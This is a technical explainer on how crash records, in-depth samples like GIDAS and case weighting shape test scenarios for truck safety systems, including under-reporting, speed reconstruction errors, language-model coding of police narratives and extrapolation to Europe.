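In the pedestrian lap, a dummy moved out from behind the corner of a building at 6 km/h and crossed from left to right as the truck approached another right turn. Even without the pedestrian, the drivers slowed to 3.3 km/h on average because they could not see round the corner. With the pedestrian, they slowed to 0.9 km/h and did so about 2 m earlier. Speeds with and without the pedestrian began to differ only 14 m before the junction.

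The pedestrian lap matches neither group of GIDAS crashes, in which the truck was either pulling away from a standstill with someone hidden below the windscreen or driving through at 23 km/h with a driver who failed to brake. The cyclist lap is closer to the real crashes in its geometry, but the cyclist was always visible in one of the mirrors or directly before the truck reached the junction, whereas most of the GIDAS truck drivers with a recorded cause had been unable to see the cyclist. All thirteen drivers noticed both dummies, and the truck was at least 2.7 seconds from the crossing point in every encounter.

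Schindler and Bianchi Piccinini intended to record normal driving, and their results can serve as a model of an attentive driver in counterfactual simulations. The truck had no turning assistant that signalled to the driver, so the experiment cannot show whether a driver who has missed a cyclist reacts to a lamp within 1.4 seconds. On the final lap, with no dummy present, the drivers looked towards the front right more often than on their first laps. After one surprise they had started to expect another, so an experiment that tests this reaction can probably get only one realistic response from each driver.

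## What do crash records leave out or get wrong?

Faults in crash records carry over into the test scenarios engineers build from them. If crashes are missing from the file, a type of conflict looks rarer than it is. If a variable is missing, someone has to guess a scenario parameter. A wrong code puts a case in the wrong group. Without data on how much people drive in given conditions, nobody can turn crash counts into risks.

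### Crashes that never reach the file

GIDAS teams go only to crashes that the police report, so crashes the police never hear of are missing from the in-depth data too. Researchers estimate the gap by comparing police files with hospital files, ideally person by person. *Reducing Serious Injuries on European Roads* (2025), a survey by the non-profit European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), collects such comparisons. *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*, by Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues, linked the two kinds of file for British Columbia, Canada.

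| Place | Injured people | Share in police files |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2023 | Seriously injured, motor vehicle involved | about 65% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Seriously injured, no motor vehicle involved | about 12% |
| Norway | All seriously injured | about 37% |
| Czechia, 2012–2021 | All in the health insurance data | 43% |
| Czechia, 2012–2021 | Cyclists in the health insurance data | 17–19% |
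| British Columbia, 2015–2019 | Drivers in hospital after a motor vehicle collision | 61% |
| British Columbia, 2015–2019 | Pedestrians in hospital after a motor vehicle collision | 48% |
| British Columbia, 2015–2019 | Cyclists in hospital after a motor vehicle collision | 46% |

Only some of these rows apply to trucks. Much of the gap in the general figures comes from cyclists who fall without hitting anyone, which nobody reports to the police. In Belgium, police counted 3,270 seriously injured people in 2023, while hospitals admitted 14,343. ETSC's *Hospital data reveals four times more serious road injuries than police records* (2026) attributes the difference largely to single-vehicle crashes. Every truck crash involves a motor vehicle, so the first Dutch row and the Canadian rows are the better guide. The reporting rate for trucks may be higher still, because police learn of severe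 injuries more often than slight ones.

The Canadian figures for cyclists and pedestrians are probably too low. About a quarter of the police records on seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians lacked the details needed to match the record to a person, whereas every driver's record had those details. Police in British Columbia can also choose whether to attend a non-fatal crash, while German police must attend every crash with an injury.

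Even so, the Canadian rates give a rough idea of how much under-reporting could distort a list of scenarios. Dividing the AEROFLEX counts of 106 rear-end, 43 cyclist and 34 pedestrian cases by the rates of 0.61, 0.46 and 0.48 gives about 173, 94 and 71. Rear-end cases fall from 58% to 51% of the combined total, and cyclist cases rise from 23% to 28%. The order stays the same, so gaps of this size would affect the weight of each scenario more than the choice of scenarios.

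Gaps within a scenario are harder to spot. Branion-Calles and colleagues found that hospitalised pedestrians aged 15 or younger had about twice the odds of being missing from both police and insurance files as those aged 45 to 54. If the same holds for truck crashes, the files contain too few children, who are the hardest people to see from a high cab. An engineer who based the test dummy's height on those files would then choose one that is too tall.

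Hospital data can correct police totals. Dutch researchers match police and hospital records by date of birth, gender, region and time, then use capture-recapture to estimate how many people are in neither file. If the police have 400 people, the hospitals have 600, and 300 appear in both, the police recorded half of the hospital patients. If they also recorded half of all the people hurt, the true total is 400 / 0.5 = 800. The method requires that being in one file does not change a person's chance of being in the other. That is doubtful, since a badly hurt person is more likely to be in both, which makes the estimate too low.

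Hospital files cannot supply new scenarios, because they record neither where the crash happened nor how the vehicles moved. They also contain coding errors. ETSC cites two Finnish studies in which the standard conversion from diagnosis codes to injury severity missed 21% and 34% of serious injuries. *Poor correlation between sources on vulnerable road users* (2025), a conference abstract, reports more bicycle injuries in hospital data but more pedestrian injuries in police data, so hospital figures are not always more complete. Linking hospital and police records does provide a correction factor for each type of road user, which analysts can use to weight a sample.

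CARE and GIDAS leave out crashes that injured nobody, and hospital files cannot fill that gap. The median speed of 50 km/h in the AEROFLEX rear-end cases is therefore a median for injury crashes only. Slow collisions in traffic are mostly missing, and the Freightliner that stopped from 80 km/h but hit the target at low speed would have caused crashes of that kind. American police files include damage-only crashes, which may be one reason low speeds dominate the US figures.

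Crash databases leave out near misses. They include drivers who failed to stop for a pedestrian but not those who stopped in time, so they cannot show how often drivers handle the same situation well. Crash data also become outdated. The AEROFLEX cases date from 2000 to 2017, but the EU did not require emergency braking on newly registered heavy trucks until November 2015, so the cases mostly describe trucks without the system that the scenarios now test.

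### Speeds that nobody measured

Police files rarely contain a reliable speed before impact, and when they do, it is usually a calculated one. Johannsen and colleagues note that users of the pre-crash matrix, mainly car makers and safety system developers, accept the lower accuracy before impact. The size of the error depends on the case. In the earlier example of a truck reconstructed at about 59 km/h, the error comes from the inputs to the braking formula, each of which is itself an estimate. The error margins in this table are plausible values chosen for illustration.

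| Input | Margin | Effect on the initial speed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration, 6 m/s² | ±1 m/s² | ±4.4 km/h |
| Length of the marks, 20 m | ±2 m | ±2.7 km/h |
| Collision speed, 18 km/h | ±5 km/h | ±1.5 km/h |

If the three errors are independent, they combine to √(4.4² + 2.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.4 km/h. Most of the combined error comes from the deceleration, which depends on load, tyres and road surface.

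An error of 5 km/h in a truck's reconstructed speed can reverse the result of a counterfactual simulation. A truck braking at 8 m/s² needs about 17 m to stop from 59 km/h and about 20 m from 64 km/h. If the simulated system starts full braking 18 m before a standing car, the truck stops in time at the reconstructed speed of 59 km/h but hits the car if its true speed was 64 km/h. Over many cases such errors partly cancel, as long as they are as often too high as too low.

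Some errors are always in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. A tyre usually leaves visible marks only once it is braking hard, and the truck has already slowed by then. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to build up to 6 m/s², the truck loses about 4 km/h before the first mark, and every speed calculated from the marks without allowing for this is too low by that amount.

Some details leave no trace, such as how the five drivers in the cases of Johannsen and colleagues had adjusted their mirrors. The researchers used the legal minimum field of view because they expected real mirrors to show more but drivers to adjust them badly. They expected these two effects to cancel out.

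Speeds are hardest to reconstruct for cyclists. Schindler and colleagues had no reliable cyclist speeds for their 43 right-turn crashes. A likely reason is that investigators often calculate speeds from how much each vehicle's motion changed in the impact. If a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together hit a 20-tonne truck at 20 km/h, the truck's speed changes by less than 0.1 km/h, which is too little to detect from traces on the road.

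The missing speed matters because it determines where the cyclist was relative to the truck. In the earlier example of a concrete scenario, the cyclist rides at 20 km/h and starts about 11 m further from the collision point than the truck's front. At 15 km/h, the distance would be only about 6 m. The slower cyclist might be level with the back of the tractor unit and the faster one level with the trailer, and a sensor could detect one and miss the other. The crash file doesn't contain enough information to choose which position to test.

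Event data recorders would replace some of these calculations with measurements. UN Regulation 169, the international rule for recorders in heavy vehicles, entered into force on 20 June 2024, according to the United Nations treaty register. The EU has required recorders in new types of truck and bus since 7 January 2026 and will require them in all newly registered trucks and buses from 7 January 2029, according to EUDARTS's *EDR in Europe*. The European Commission has set out approval tests for recorders submitted either as part of a truck or as separate units.

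For rear-end crashes this should help a good deal, especially where the vehicle ahead has a recorder as well. For right turns it will help much less:

- **Few cases.** GIDAS collected 43 right-turn crashes with heavy trucks in 18 years, or about 2.4 a year. Even if every truck had a recorder and investigators could read it as often as the Dresden team managed with cars (26 of 35), they would get fewer than two recordings a year.
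- **One side only.** The truck's recorder stores the truck's movements, so the cyclist's speed remains unknown.
- **The trigger.** A recorder that saves data only after a sudden change in speed might save nothing when a truck hits a bicycle.

The trigger for storing data is still under discussion for automated trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 169* lists a January 2026 paper by two industry associations on what the trigger should be in automated heavy vehicles.

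### Codes that do not match

Most scenario lists give extra weight to severe crashes, but severity is one of the less reliable entries in a police file. In British Columbia, police define a major injury as one that requires an overnight hospital stay. Only half of the drivers whom police recorded as seriously injured or killed had a matching hospital admission. Some of the others had died before they could be admitted, but Branion-Calles and colleagues conclude that police do not reliably identify which injuries require admission.

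The recorded severity of an injury depends on the form as well as the officer. Most British police forces now select injuries, such as a fractured leg, from a list, and the system derives the severity. ETSC reports that adjusting earlier figures to this method raises the estimated number of people killed or seriously injured by about 40%.

The differences between countries are larger still. Greece records about one serious injury for every road death and Germany about 21. ETSC attributes this gap mainly to better reporting in Germany. Any European total of severe crashes therefore over-represents countries that record injuries well.

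Italy does not separate serious from slight injuries, and the assumption that 14% of injuries are serious affects more than the CARE totals. Italy supplies 5,237 (65%) of the 8,052 severe crashes in the three national files that Schindler and colleagues compared. If they applied the 14% to every crash type alike, serious injuries in Italy would have the same mix of crash types as all injuries there, and only the Italian deaths could show that one type is more dangerous than another. The finding that crashes with cyclists and pedestrians are more prominent among severe cases would then rest on Italian deaths and on Swedish and Spanish records.

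Recoding the three national files into one scheme also prevented Schindler and colleagues from comparing detailed scenarios between countries, so the data cannot show whether crashes in which a truck turns right across a cyclist's path are as common in Spain as in Germany. The Italian file lacks light conditions, so any comparison of day and night excludes more than two-thirds of the crashes.

Truck type explains some of the gap between the earlier estimates of blame (25% of truck drivers at fault in European in-depth data, over 80% in Wyoming). DEKRA's *A Positive Trend* (2018) reports that German police in 2016 held 64.4% of small-truck drivers in injury crashes mainly responsible, but only 50.6% of articulated-lorry drivers. The difference in method probably explains more, since the Wyoming researchers worked from traffic violations. In fatal crashes, police may also hear only the truck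 driver's account, because most of the people killed are outside the truck (612 of 745 in Germany in 2016).

An engineer should not use blame to decide which crashes a safety system could influence. A truck's emergency braking can help when a car cuts in and brakes sharply, even though the police will blame the car driver.

In-depth crash investigators code causes in incompatible ways. *Characteristics And Causes Of Heavy Goods Vehicles And Buses Accidents In Europe* (Evgenikos, Yannis and colleagues, 2016) used a system that gives each road user one critical event, such as acting too late, and links it to a chain of causes. Of 195 such links for truck and bus drivers, 43 connected missing information to a wrong reading of the situation, 23 connected a permanent blind spot to a missed observation, and 13 connected distraction to a missed observation. GIDAS investigators instead sort causes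 by the step at which the driver failed, so researchers cannot combine the two sets of results or use one to check the other.

### Reading the officer's own words

Police officers also write a short narrative of each crash, and language models can now read these narratives in bulk. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used a model called Jev to code 195,857 Texas narratives. Jev picks answers from a fixed list and attaches a probability to each. Compared with human readers of the same texts, it had an F1 score of 0.908, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. One of two larger language models scored 0.059 higher. Coding all five million narratives in the Texas file would cost about $774.

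When the researchers added the narrative variables to the coded fields, the number of injury and fatal crashes linked to nine contributing factors rose by 10,747 a year. This fits the usual pattern in police data, where officers omit a factor that was present far more often than they record one that was absent. Jev's probabilities needed correcting first because they overstated how common the factors were. The human readers judged only what the officer had written, so a high score does not mean the officer was right.

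The harder limit is what officers write down. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models on narratives, averaging 35 words, of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The table compares the best model overall, GPT-5.5 (High), with always guessing the most common answer.

| Field | Model agrees with the official code | Always guessing the most common code |
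|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Manner of collision | 78.8% | 54.5% |
| Road surface | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Light | 0.6% | 55.3% |

For light and road surface, the models nearly always answered that they could not tell, as instructed when the text gave no clue. A better model could not recover details that the text left out, such as a wet road. Simple keyword rules did about as well as the best model once Bharati and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. The model also coded 18% of angle collisions as head-on, which would turn a junction scenario into an oncoming one.

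For scenarios, the most useful information to extract from crash narratives is who was moving where. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) extracts travel direction, manner of collision and crash type from an in-depth sample of American crashes, and leaves impact points and driver behaviour for later work. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) tests ways to identify secondary crashes in Kentucky. These are crashes that follow from an earlier one, and would include trucks running into the resulting queue. According to Rafe and Das, a smaller model trained on labelled Kentucky narratives beat general language models at this task at a fraction of the cost.

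*TRACE* (2026) rebuilds crashes from American reports in CARLA, a driving simulator. It accepts a report only if it includes the coordinates, the road layout and the type of path each vehicle took before the crash. It does not require the vehicles' speeds, so a rebuilt crash may have the right geometry but guessed timing.

### Counts without traffic

In CARE, 78% of truck crashes happen in daylight. Schindler and colleagues stress that this does not mean daylight is more dangerous, because trucks also do most of their driving by day. Estimating risk from crash counts requires data on exposure, the amount of driving done under each condition.

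German figures for 2016 show why distance travelled matters. About 381,000 car drivers and 32,000 goods vehicle drivers were in injury crashes, but cars drove 625 billion km and goods vehicles 82 billion. DEKRA calculates that this is 610 car drivers and 390 goods vehicle drivers per billion km, so a car was about 1.6 times as likely per kilometre as a goods vehicle to be in an injury crash.

Truck mileage totals may exist for a whole country, but hardly ever for trucks turning right at night in the rain. Even at the national level, Evgenikos and colleagues found no reliable and comparable truck mileage across EU countries, so they divided deaths by population instead. In 2013, crashes involving heavy goods vehicles killed 759 people in Germany and 748 in Poland, or 9.3 and 19.4 per million inhabitants. Population is a poor substitute for truck traffic, since a small country on a transit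 route has many trucks and few inhabitants.

Schindler and colleagues suggest induced exposure, a method that estimates driving from the crash file itself. It treats drivers who were hit through no fault of their own as a random sample of the traffic. If 17% of the blameless truck drivers were hit in the dark, trucks presumably do about 17% of their driving in the dark. Suppose a file of two-vehicle crashes contains these trucks:

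| | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver responsible | 400 | 180 |
| Truck driver not responsible | 500 | 100 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the crashes that truck drivers caused (69%) happened in daylight. But per kilometre driven, a truck driver is about 2.25 times as likely to cause a crash in darkness as in daylight (1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25).

The method depends on the blame codes, which are among the least reliable in the file. If police wrongly blamed just 20 of the 180 truck drivers at night, the true ratio in darkness is 160 / 120 ≈ 1.3, and the relative risk drops to about 1.7. Blameless drivers may also not be a random sample of drivers on the road. A badly lit trailer is more likely to be struck from behind at night, so night driving looks more common and less risky than it is.

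Crash counts and crash risk are both useful for choosing tests. The count shows how many crashes a system could prevent in daylight. The higher risk in darkness shows that something about darkness makes driving harder, which is a reason to test a camera in the dark even if most crashes happen by day. Euro NCAP runs its truck rear-end tests only in daylight.

Recordings from fleets and dashcams could supply exposure data directly, along with the near misses that crash files leave out. Schindler and colleagues propose comparing the causes they found with recordings of everyday driving. Crashes would still be scarce in such recordings. At 390 injury crashes per billion km, a truck that covers 100,000 km a year has one about every 26 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such trucks would record about 39 a year. Only a few of those would be right turns across a cyclist, and a camera behind the windscreen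 would not show most of the cyclists because they come up from behind along the side of the truck. Companies that fit cameras may also run safer fleets, so their recordings would need correcting for that before being used to describe truck traffic as a whole.

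## How can a few hundred cases stand for a whole country?

German police recorded 302,656 injury crashes in 2017, while the GIDAS teams document about 2,000 a year. The sample of heavy trucks is far smaller. The AEROFLEX researchers had 1,091 trucks from 18 years of crashes. Researchers have to know how such cases got into the sample, and correct for it, before using them to describe Germany, let alone Europe.

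### How the sample becomes skewed

Each team works two six-hour shifts a day and switches to the other twelve hours the following week, so over a year it covers half of all hours, spread evenly across times of day and seasons. If the police told the team about every injury crash during its shifts, and the team reached them all, every injury crash would have a one-in-two chance of selection.

In practice, a crash's chance of being included in the sample depends heavily on its severity. Pfeiffer and Schmidt give the rates for the Hannover area in 2000 in *Statistical and Methodological Foundations of the GIDAS Accident Survey System*.

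| Worst injury | Crashes reported to the team | Reported crashes the team documented | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 34.3% | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| Serious | 66.3% | 88.4% | 58.6% |
| Fatal | 75.0% | 96.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two. A fatal crash was 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample as a crash with slight injuries, and most of the difference arose before the team set off. VUFO gives two reasons. The police control room often does not know how badly anyone is hurt, so it reports the obviously serious crashes more reliably. Also, some people see a doctor only hours or days later. The police then reclassify the crash as an injury crash, but the investigators almost never hear about it.

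The alarm procedure also changes over time. According to VUFO's *Newsletter 2024-2* (2024), a new system at the Dresden police has since mid-2024 also alerted the team to crashes that officers first logged as damage-only and later found to involve injuries. This should bring in more slight-injury cases, so each one from 2025 probably stands for fewer crashes than one from 2015. Analyses that pool these years should therefore weight cases from before and after the change separately.

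The other source of skew is region. Hannover and Dresden supply nearly all GIDAS cases because the Munich team only started in 2023. A road layout or traffic mix that is rare in all three areas will be rare in the sample, no matter how well the alarm works.

### What a case weight does

The usual way to calculate a case weight, the number of real crashes that one sampled case stands for, is post-stratification. The analyst divides the crashes into cells, using features that both the sample and the national statistics record, and calculates for each cell

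weight = national count in the cell / sampled cases in the cell

Suppose investigators have 100 cases of trucks running into the vehicle ahead and have simulated an emergency braking system in each one. The national file records 2,000 such crashes a year. These numbers are invented, but the example overrepresents severe crashes, as the real sample does.

| Cell | Sampled cases | Crashes nationwide | Weight | Cases the system avoids |
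|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, slight injury | 20 | 700 | 35 | 12 (60%) |
| Motorway, severe injury | 30 | 240 | 8 | 12 (40%) |
| Other road, slight injury | 30 | 960 | 32 | 27 (90%) |
| Other road, severe injury | 20 | 100 | 5 | 14 (70%) |

Without weights, the system avoids 65 of 100 crashes, or 65%. With weights, it avoids

12 × 35 + 12 × 8 + 27 × 32 + 14 × 5 = 1,450

of 2,000 crashes, or 72.5%. The rate rises because severe crashes, which the system avoids less often, make up half of the sample but only 17% of the national total.

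Medians change in the same way. To find a weighted median, the analyst sorts the cases by speed and adds up their weights until they reach half of the total. Take five trucks from the example:

| Truck speed | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 32 | 32 |
| 45 km/h | 32 | 64 |
| 60 km/h | 5 | 69 |
| 80 km/h | 8 | 77 |
| 85 km/h | 35 | 112 |

The unweighted median is 60 km/h. The weighted median is 45 km/h, the speed at which the running total of the weights passes 56, half of the total weight. A test speed based on the weighted median would therefore be 15 km/h lower.

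Weighting assumes that the sampled crashes in a cell resemble the ones the team never saw, which is doubtful for slight injuries. If the control room mostly fails to report the mildest crashes, and these are also the slowest, the 20 motorway cases are too fast on average, and giving each a weight of 35 does not correct this. Finer cells would help, but dividing the sample further soon leaves some of them empty. An empty cell cannot be weighted, so the analyst has to merge it with a neighbour.

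### When only the totals are known

National tables often give the number of crashes by road type and by severity, but not by the two combined. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, works with these separate totals, known as margins. In the example, the analyst would know only that 940 crashes happened on motorways and 1,060 on other roads, and that 1,660 were slight and 340 severe.

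1. Multiply the motorway cases by 940/50 and the others by 1,060/50, so that the road totals fit.
2. Multiply the slight and severe cells so that the severity totals fit. This disturbs the road totals.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes the table noticeably.

| | Motorway, slight | Motorway, severe | Other, slight | Other, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled cases | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
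| After fitting the road totals | 376 | 564 | 636 | 424 |
| After fitting the severity totals | 617 | 194 | 1,043 | 146 |
| After fitting the road totals again | 715 | 225 | 930 | 130 |
| Final result | 724 | 216 | 936 | 124 |
| True counts | 700 | 240 | 960 | 100 |

Dividing the final result by the sampled cases gives weights of 36.2, 7.2, 31.2 and 6.2.

The result is close to the true counts but not equal to them, and more rounds would not help. The margins contain no information about how road type and severity are related, so raking keeps the relationship found in the sample. In the sample, the odds of a severe injury are 2.25 times as high on a motorway as elsewhere, compared with 3.3 times as high in the invented country.

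The weighted avoidance rate is again 72.5%, because in this example severe injury lowers the rate by 20 percentage points on both kinds of road. If the system did badly only in severe motorway crashes, the weighted rate would be too high, because 24 crashes are missing from that cell.

### What large weights cost

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, because a few cases then decide the result. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

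n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the weights from the post-stratification example, this is 2,000² / 57,640 ≈ 69. The 100 cases are worth about 69.

The loss grows quickly when cells become small. Suppose the analyst also separates day from night. Only 2 of the 20 motorway cases with slight injuries happened at night, but nationally 250 of the 700 such crashes did. Each night case then has a weight of 125, and each of the 18 day cases has a weight of 25. The effective sample size falls to 53. If the simulated truck had just missed the vehicle ahead in one of the two night cases instead of just hitting it, the national avoidance rate would rise by more than six percentage points.

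Weight trimming limits the influence of heavily weighted cases. The analyst sets a maximum weight and spreads the excess over the other cases in proportion to their weights. With a maximum of 60, the two night cases lose 130 crashes between them to the other 98 cases. The effective sample size rises to 68, and a changed outcome in one night case moves the rate by only three percentage points. But night-time motorway crashes with slight injuries now make up 6% of the weighted total instead of 12.5%, so the estimate is steadier but biased. No formula gives the right maximum. It makes sense to publish the result with and without trimming, since a conclusion that holds in only one of them depends on a couple of crashes.

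### Weights fixed in advance

The American CRSS file also comes with weights, but NHTSA calculates them from how it samples police reports that have already been written. It draws areas of the country, then police agencies within them, then individual reports, so it knows the chance of selection at every stage. A report's weight is the inverse of its overall chance of selection. If an area had a 1 in 10 chance, an agency in it 1 in 4, and a report 1 in 25, the report has a weight of 10 × 4 × 25 = 1,000. NHTSA can deliberately draw more of the rarer severe crashes without distorting the totals, because those crashes get lower weights. FARS includes every fatal crash, so each case has a weight of one.

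GIDAS has no list of crashes to draw from, since they have not happened yet when the shift begins. The shift plan is a random design, but the alarm is not, and nobody sets its probabilities. One can still calculate weights for Hannover in 2000 as the inverse of each crash's chance of selection. Since the team works half the hours, a slight crash had a 14.5% chance and a weight of 6.9, while a fatal one had a 36% chance and a weight of 2.8. These look like CRSS weights, but Pfeiffer and Schmidt could only estimate the chances afterwards, by comparing the sample with the police records. They are in effect post-stratification weights and depend on the same assumption about the crashes the team missed.

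Weights such as those in CRSS also usually need later corrections, for instance when an agency refuses to take part. They are still a more reliable basis for national counts than the weights of an in-depth sample.

### Matching GIDAS to the police statistics

The weighting scheme in use in the early 2000s divided accidents into 24 cells by severity (three classes), location inside or outside a built-up area, and time of day (four classes). Hautzinger, Pfeiffer and Schmidt, in *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data to the Regional Level*, tested the scheme on the kind of collision, which the police also record but the scheme did not use. The table gives some of the shares for the Hannover area in 2000.

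| Kind of collision | GIDAS, unweighted | GIDAS, weighted | Police statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle moving ahead or waiting | 13.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| With a vehicle turning into or crossing a road | 31.7% | 33.2% | 27.2% |
| With a pedestrian | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| None, vehicle leaves the road to the right | 9.6% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Weighting hardly helped with rear-end collisions and increased the error for crossing vehicles. These figures cover all vehicles, so they may not hold for trucks. If they did, the 106 rear-end cases in the AEROFLEX study, which describes no weighting, would correspond to about 154, and the 34 pedestrian cases to about 26. That would raise the ratio of rear-end to pedestrian cases from about three to about six. The correction for unreported crashes in British Columbia lowered this ratio. The order of the scenarios stays the same under both corrections,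 but the ratios between them are not reliable enough to divide up test points.

Hautzinger and colleagues then weighted by severity and kind of collision instead. Although the new scheme did not use location, it put the share of crashes in built-up areas at 75.5%, almost the same as the 75.7% in the police statistics. But it made the shortage of night crashes worse. Crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. made up 6.1% of the police total, 3.3% of the raw sample and 2.8% of the weighted sample. They attribute the shortage mainly to the alarm, which worked worst in those hours. A study of tired truck drivers based on the weighted sample would therefore start with about half the night crashes it should have.

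Pfeiffer and Schmidt compared three weighting schemes, including one that weighted cases by severity, time of day and, for slight crashes only, kind of collision. They measured the mismatch with the police statistics on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit. On the 2000 data, this scheme cut the mismatch for kind of collision from 0.32 to 0.03, as intended. For accident type, the mismatch fell only from 0.38 to 0.30. For light conditions, all three schemes made it slightly worse. A more elaborate method, which scales crashes up to the shift and then shifts up to the year, brought little improvement.

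No weighting scheme improved every variable, and Pfeiffer and Schmidt recommend a separate set of weights for each important research question. Today VUFO usually weights by location, accident type and severity, which forces the accident types to match the national statistics. The weighting can't be checked on the variables that engineers most want from GIDAS, such as collision speed, because no police file contains them.

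The weights must use the injury severity that the police recorded, even where the investigators' coding is more accurate, because the official national totals are based on police records. Liers and Johannsen (2018) compared the two and found that, if the GIDAS coding were right and the same differences held everywhere in Germany, the country would have had 80,104 seriously injured people in 2016, 18.8% more than the official 67,426. Suppose the police recorded 100 people in a sample as seriously injured and the investigators counted 119. Dividing the official national total by 119 instead of 100 would make the weight 16% too low.

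### Trucks above 12 tonnes

Official German statistics separate goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes, heavier ones and semi-trailer tractors, but have no separate category for trucks above 12 tonnes. Schmidt and colleagues could therefore give only an upper limit for 2017, which was the 15,805 injury crashes involving a truck above 3.5 tonnes. Without an exact count to weight to, they weighted all GIDAS cases, including those with cars, to match the national distribution of crashes, locations and severity, and then counted the trucks. With these weights, 162 rear-end cases represent about 2,300 crashes a year.

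Panwinkler's 2015 count of 11,261 crashes provides a check on the total. Schmidt and colleagues had 28,225 GIDAS crashes for 302,656 national ones, so the average case stands for 10.7 crashes. At that rate, their 933 crashes with heavy trucks would represent about 10,000 a year. Weighting raised the estimate to 12,500, from 11% below Panwinkler's count to 11% above it, although the two years differ a little.

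A likely reason for the overshoot is that truck cases get the same weight as car cases from the same cell. This is correct only if the police are equally likely to call the team to both. A damaged truck blocking a motorway prompts more emergency calls than a damaged car, so the team may well hear about truck crashes more often. If so, each truck case should get a smaller weight.

Panwinkler used police files linked to registration data, which could supply totals for heavy trucks alone. Spreading 162 cases over 24 cells would leave fewer than seven per cell on average, but raking needs only the separate totals for road, severity and accident type. VUFO's list of 2025 projects includes one that combines specially weighted GIDAS data with special tabulations from the Federal Statistical Office, and another that examines which crashes future assistance systems for heavy trucks could influence.

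### What 43 cases can show

Weights correct a skewed sample but do not make it larger. In the AEROFLEX study, 75% of the 43 cyclists in right-turn crashes hit the truck within 2 m of its front. If the 43 were a simple random sample, the 95% interval would be

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 43) ≈ 75% ± 13 percentage points

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. If weighting reduced the effective sample size as much as in the example above, the 43 cases would be equivalent to 30 unweighted cases, and the margin would grow to about 16 points. Halving the original margin would take four times as many cases, 172 in all. At the 2.4 cases a year that GIDAS collected, that would take another 54 years.

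A small sample is least reliable for rare configurations. Four of the 43 cyclists (9%) hit the truck more than 5 m behind its front, and a method suited to small counts gives an interval of about 4% to 22% for the share in all such crashes. BASt put the impact point 6 m back in three of its eight turning tests, but these data cannot show whether such impacts are rare or make up a fifth of the crashes. A configuration that appears in none of the 43 cases could account for up to about 7% of real crashes. These ranges allow only for chance, and errors from the region or the alarm would add to the uncertainty.

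### From Germany to Europe

Projecting the results to another country uses the same arithmetic with that country's national table. In the invented example, after weighting, the braking system avoids 55% of motorway crashes and 88% of crashes on other roads. If rear-end crashes were split between road types in the same way as all heavy truck crashes (46% on motorways in Spain, 19% in Sweden), the system would avoid about 73% of them in Spain and 82% in Sweden.

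The calculation assumes that a Swedish motorway crash is as avoidable as a German one. More generally, it allows the mix of crashes to differ between countries but requires crashes of the same kind to have similar outcomes. Kreiss, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Extrapolation of GIDAS accident data to Europe*, tested this for injury severity and found that applying the German severity figures directly to other countries gave poor results. They then used decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by whichever feature best separates the outcomes, to find subgroups of crashes in which severity varied little between regions. The splits used features such as accident type and road type. To predict severity in another country, they combined the severity within each subgroup in GIDAS with that country's subgroup sizes.

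Suppose 10% of crashes in towns and 30% of those outside are severe, and 70% of German crashes happen in towns. Then 16% of all German crashes are severe. In a country with the same severity rates but only 40% of crashes in towns, the share is 22%.

Kreiss and colleagues used GIDAS data from 1999 to 2012 and checked their predictions against police data from Sweden and the United Kingdom. The predictions were good to very good for crashes in which at least one person was severely injured or killed. Raking gave satisfactory results where the target country had little data, but not where it had almost none. Sweden and the United Kingdom both keep good records, which made the test fairly easy. Greek police record far fewer serious injuries per road death than German police do, so a correct prediction for Greece would not match the Greek police data.

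Their check also covers only how badly people were hurt. Whether a braking system would avoid the same share of crashes in another country depends on the age of the trucks, the following distances and the drivers' reactions. Police files sometimes record the vehicle's age, but not the other two.

Differences in how countries code crashes create a further problem. In *An extrapolation method on European accident data*, Chanove, Pohle and colleagues (2022) wanted to project simulations of 3,926 police-recorded crashes in Saxony to the 575,711 comparable crashes in CARE, but only 15 countries supply an accident type to CARE. They therefore built an intermediate dataset from British, French, Saxon and Spanish police records, recoded to common categories. One weight adjusts the Saxon cases to this dataset by manoeuvre, vehicle type and severity, and another adjusts the dataset to CARE by location,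 junction and road class. Multiplying the two gives the weight for each case.

Weights vary widely in the published examples. A slight injury to a cyclist hit by a car at an urban junction gets a combined weight of about 8. A severe injury to a car driver who collides with a left-turning truck at a rural junction gets about 124, so it counts as much as about 15 of the cyclist cases. Britain supplied 65% of the records in the intermediate European dataset, while Spain supplied only 221 records.

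The example result from Chanove and colleagues is not credible. They suppose that a system prevents 400 urban crashes between cars and pedestrians in the Saxon data and project this to 3,500 in Europe. But 400 is 10% of the Saxon cases, while 3,500 is only 0.6% of the European ones. If Europe had the Saxon mix of crashes, the figure would be about 59,000, and it is hard to believe that such crashes are 17 times rarer in the rest of Europe. The printed formula may explain the error. It divides a group's share in the sample by its share in the target, which inverts the usual weight and favours groups that the sample already over-represents. A ratio of shares must also be multiplied by the ratio of the totals, here about 147, to give a number of crashes.

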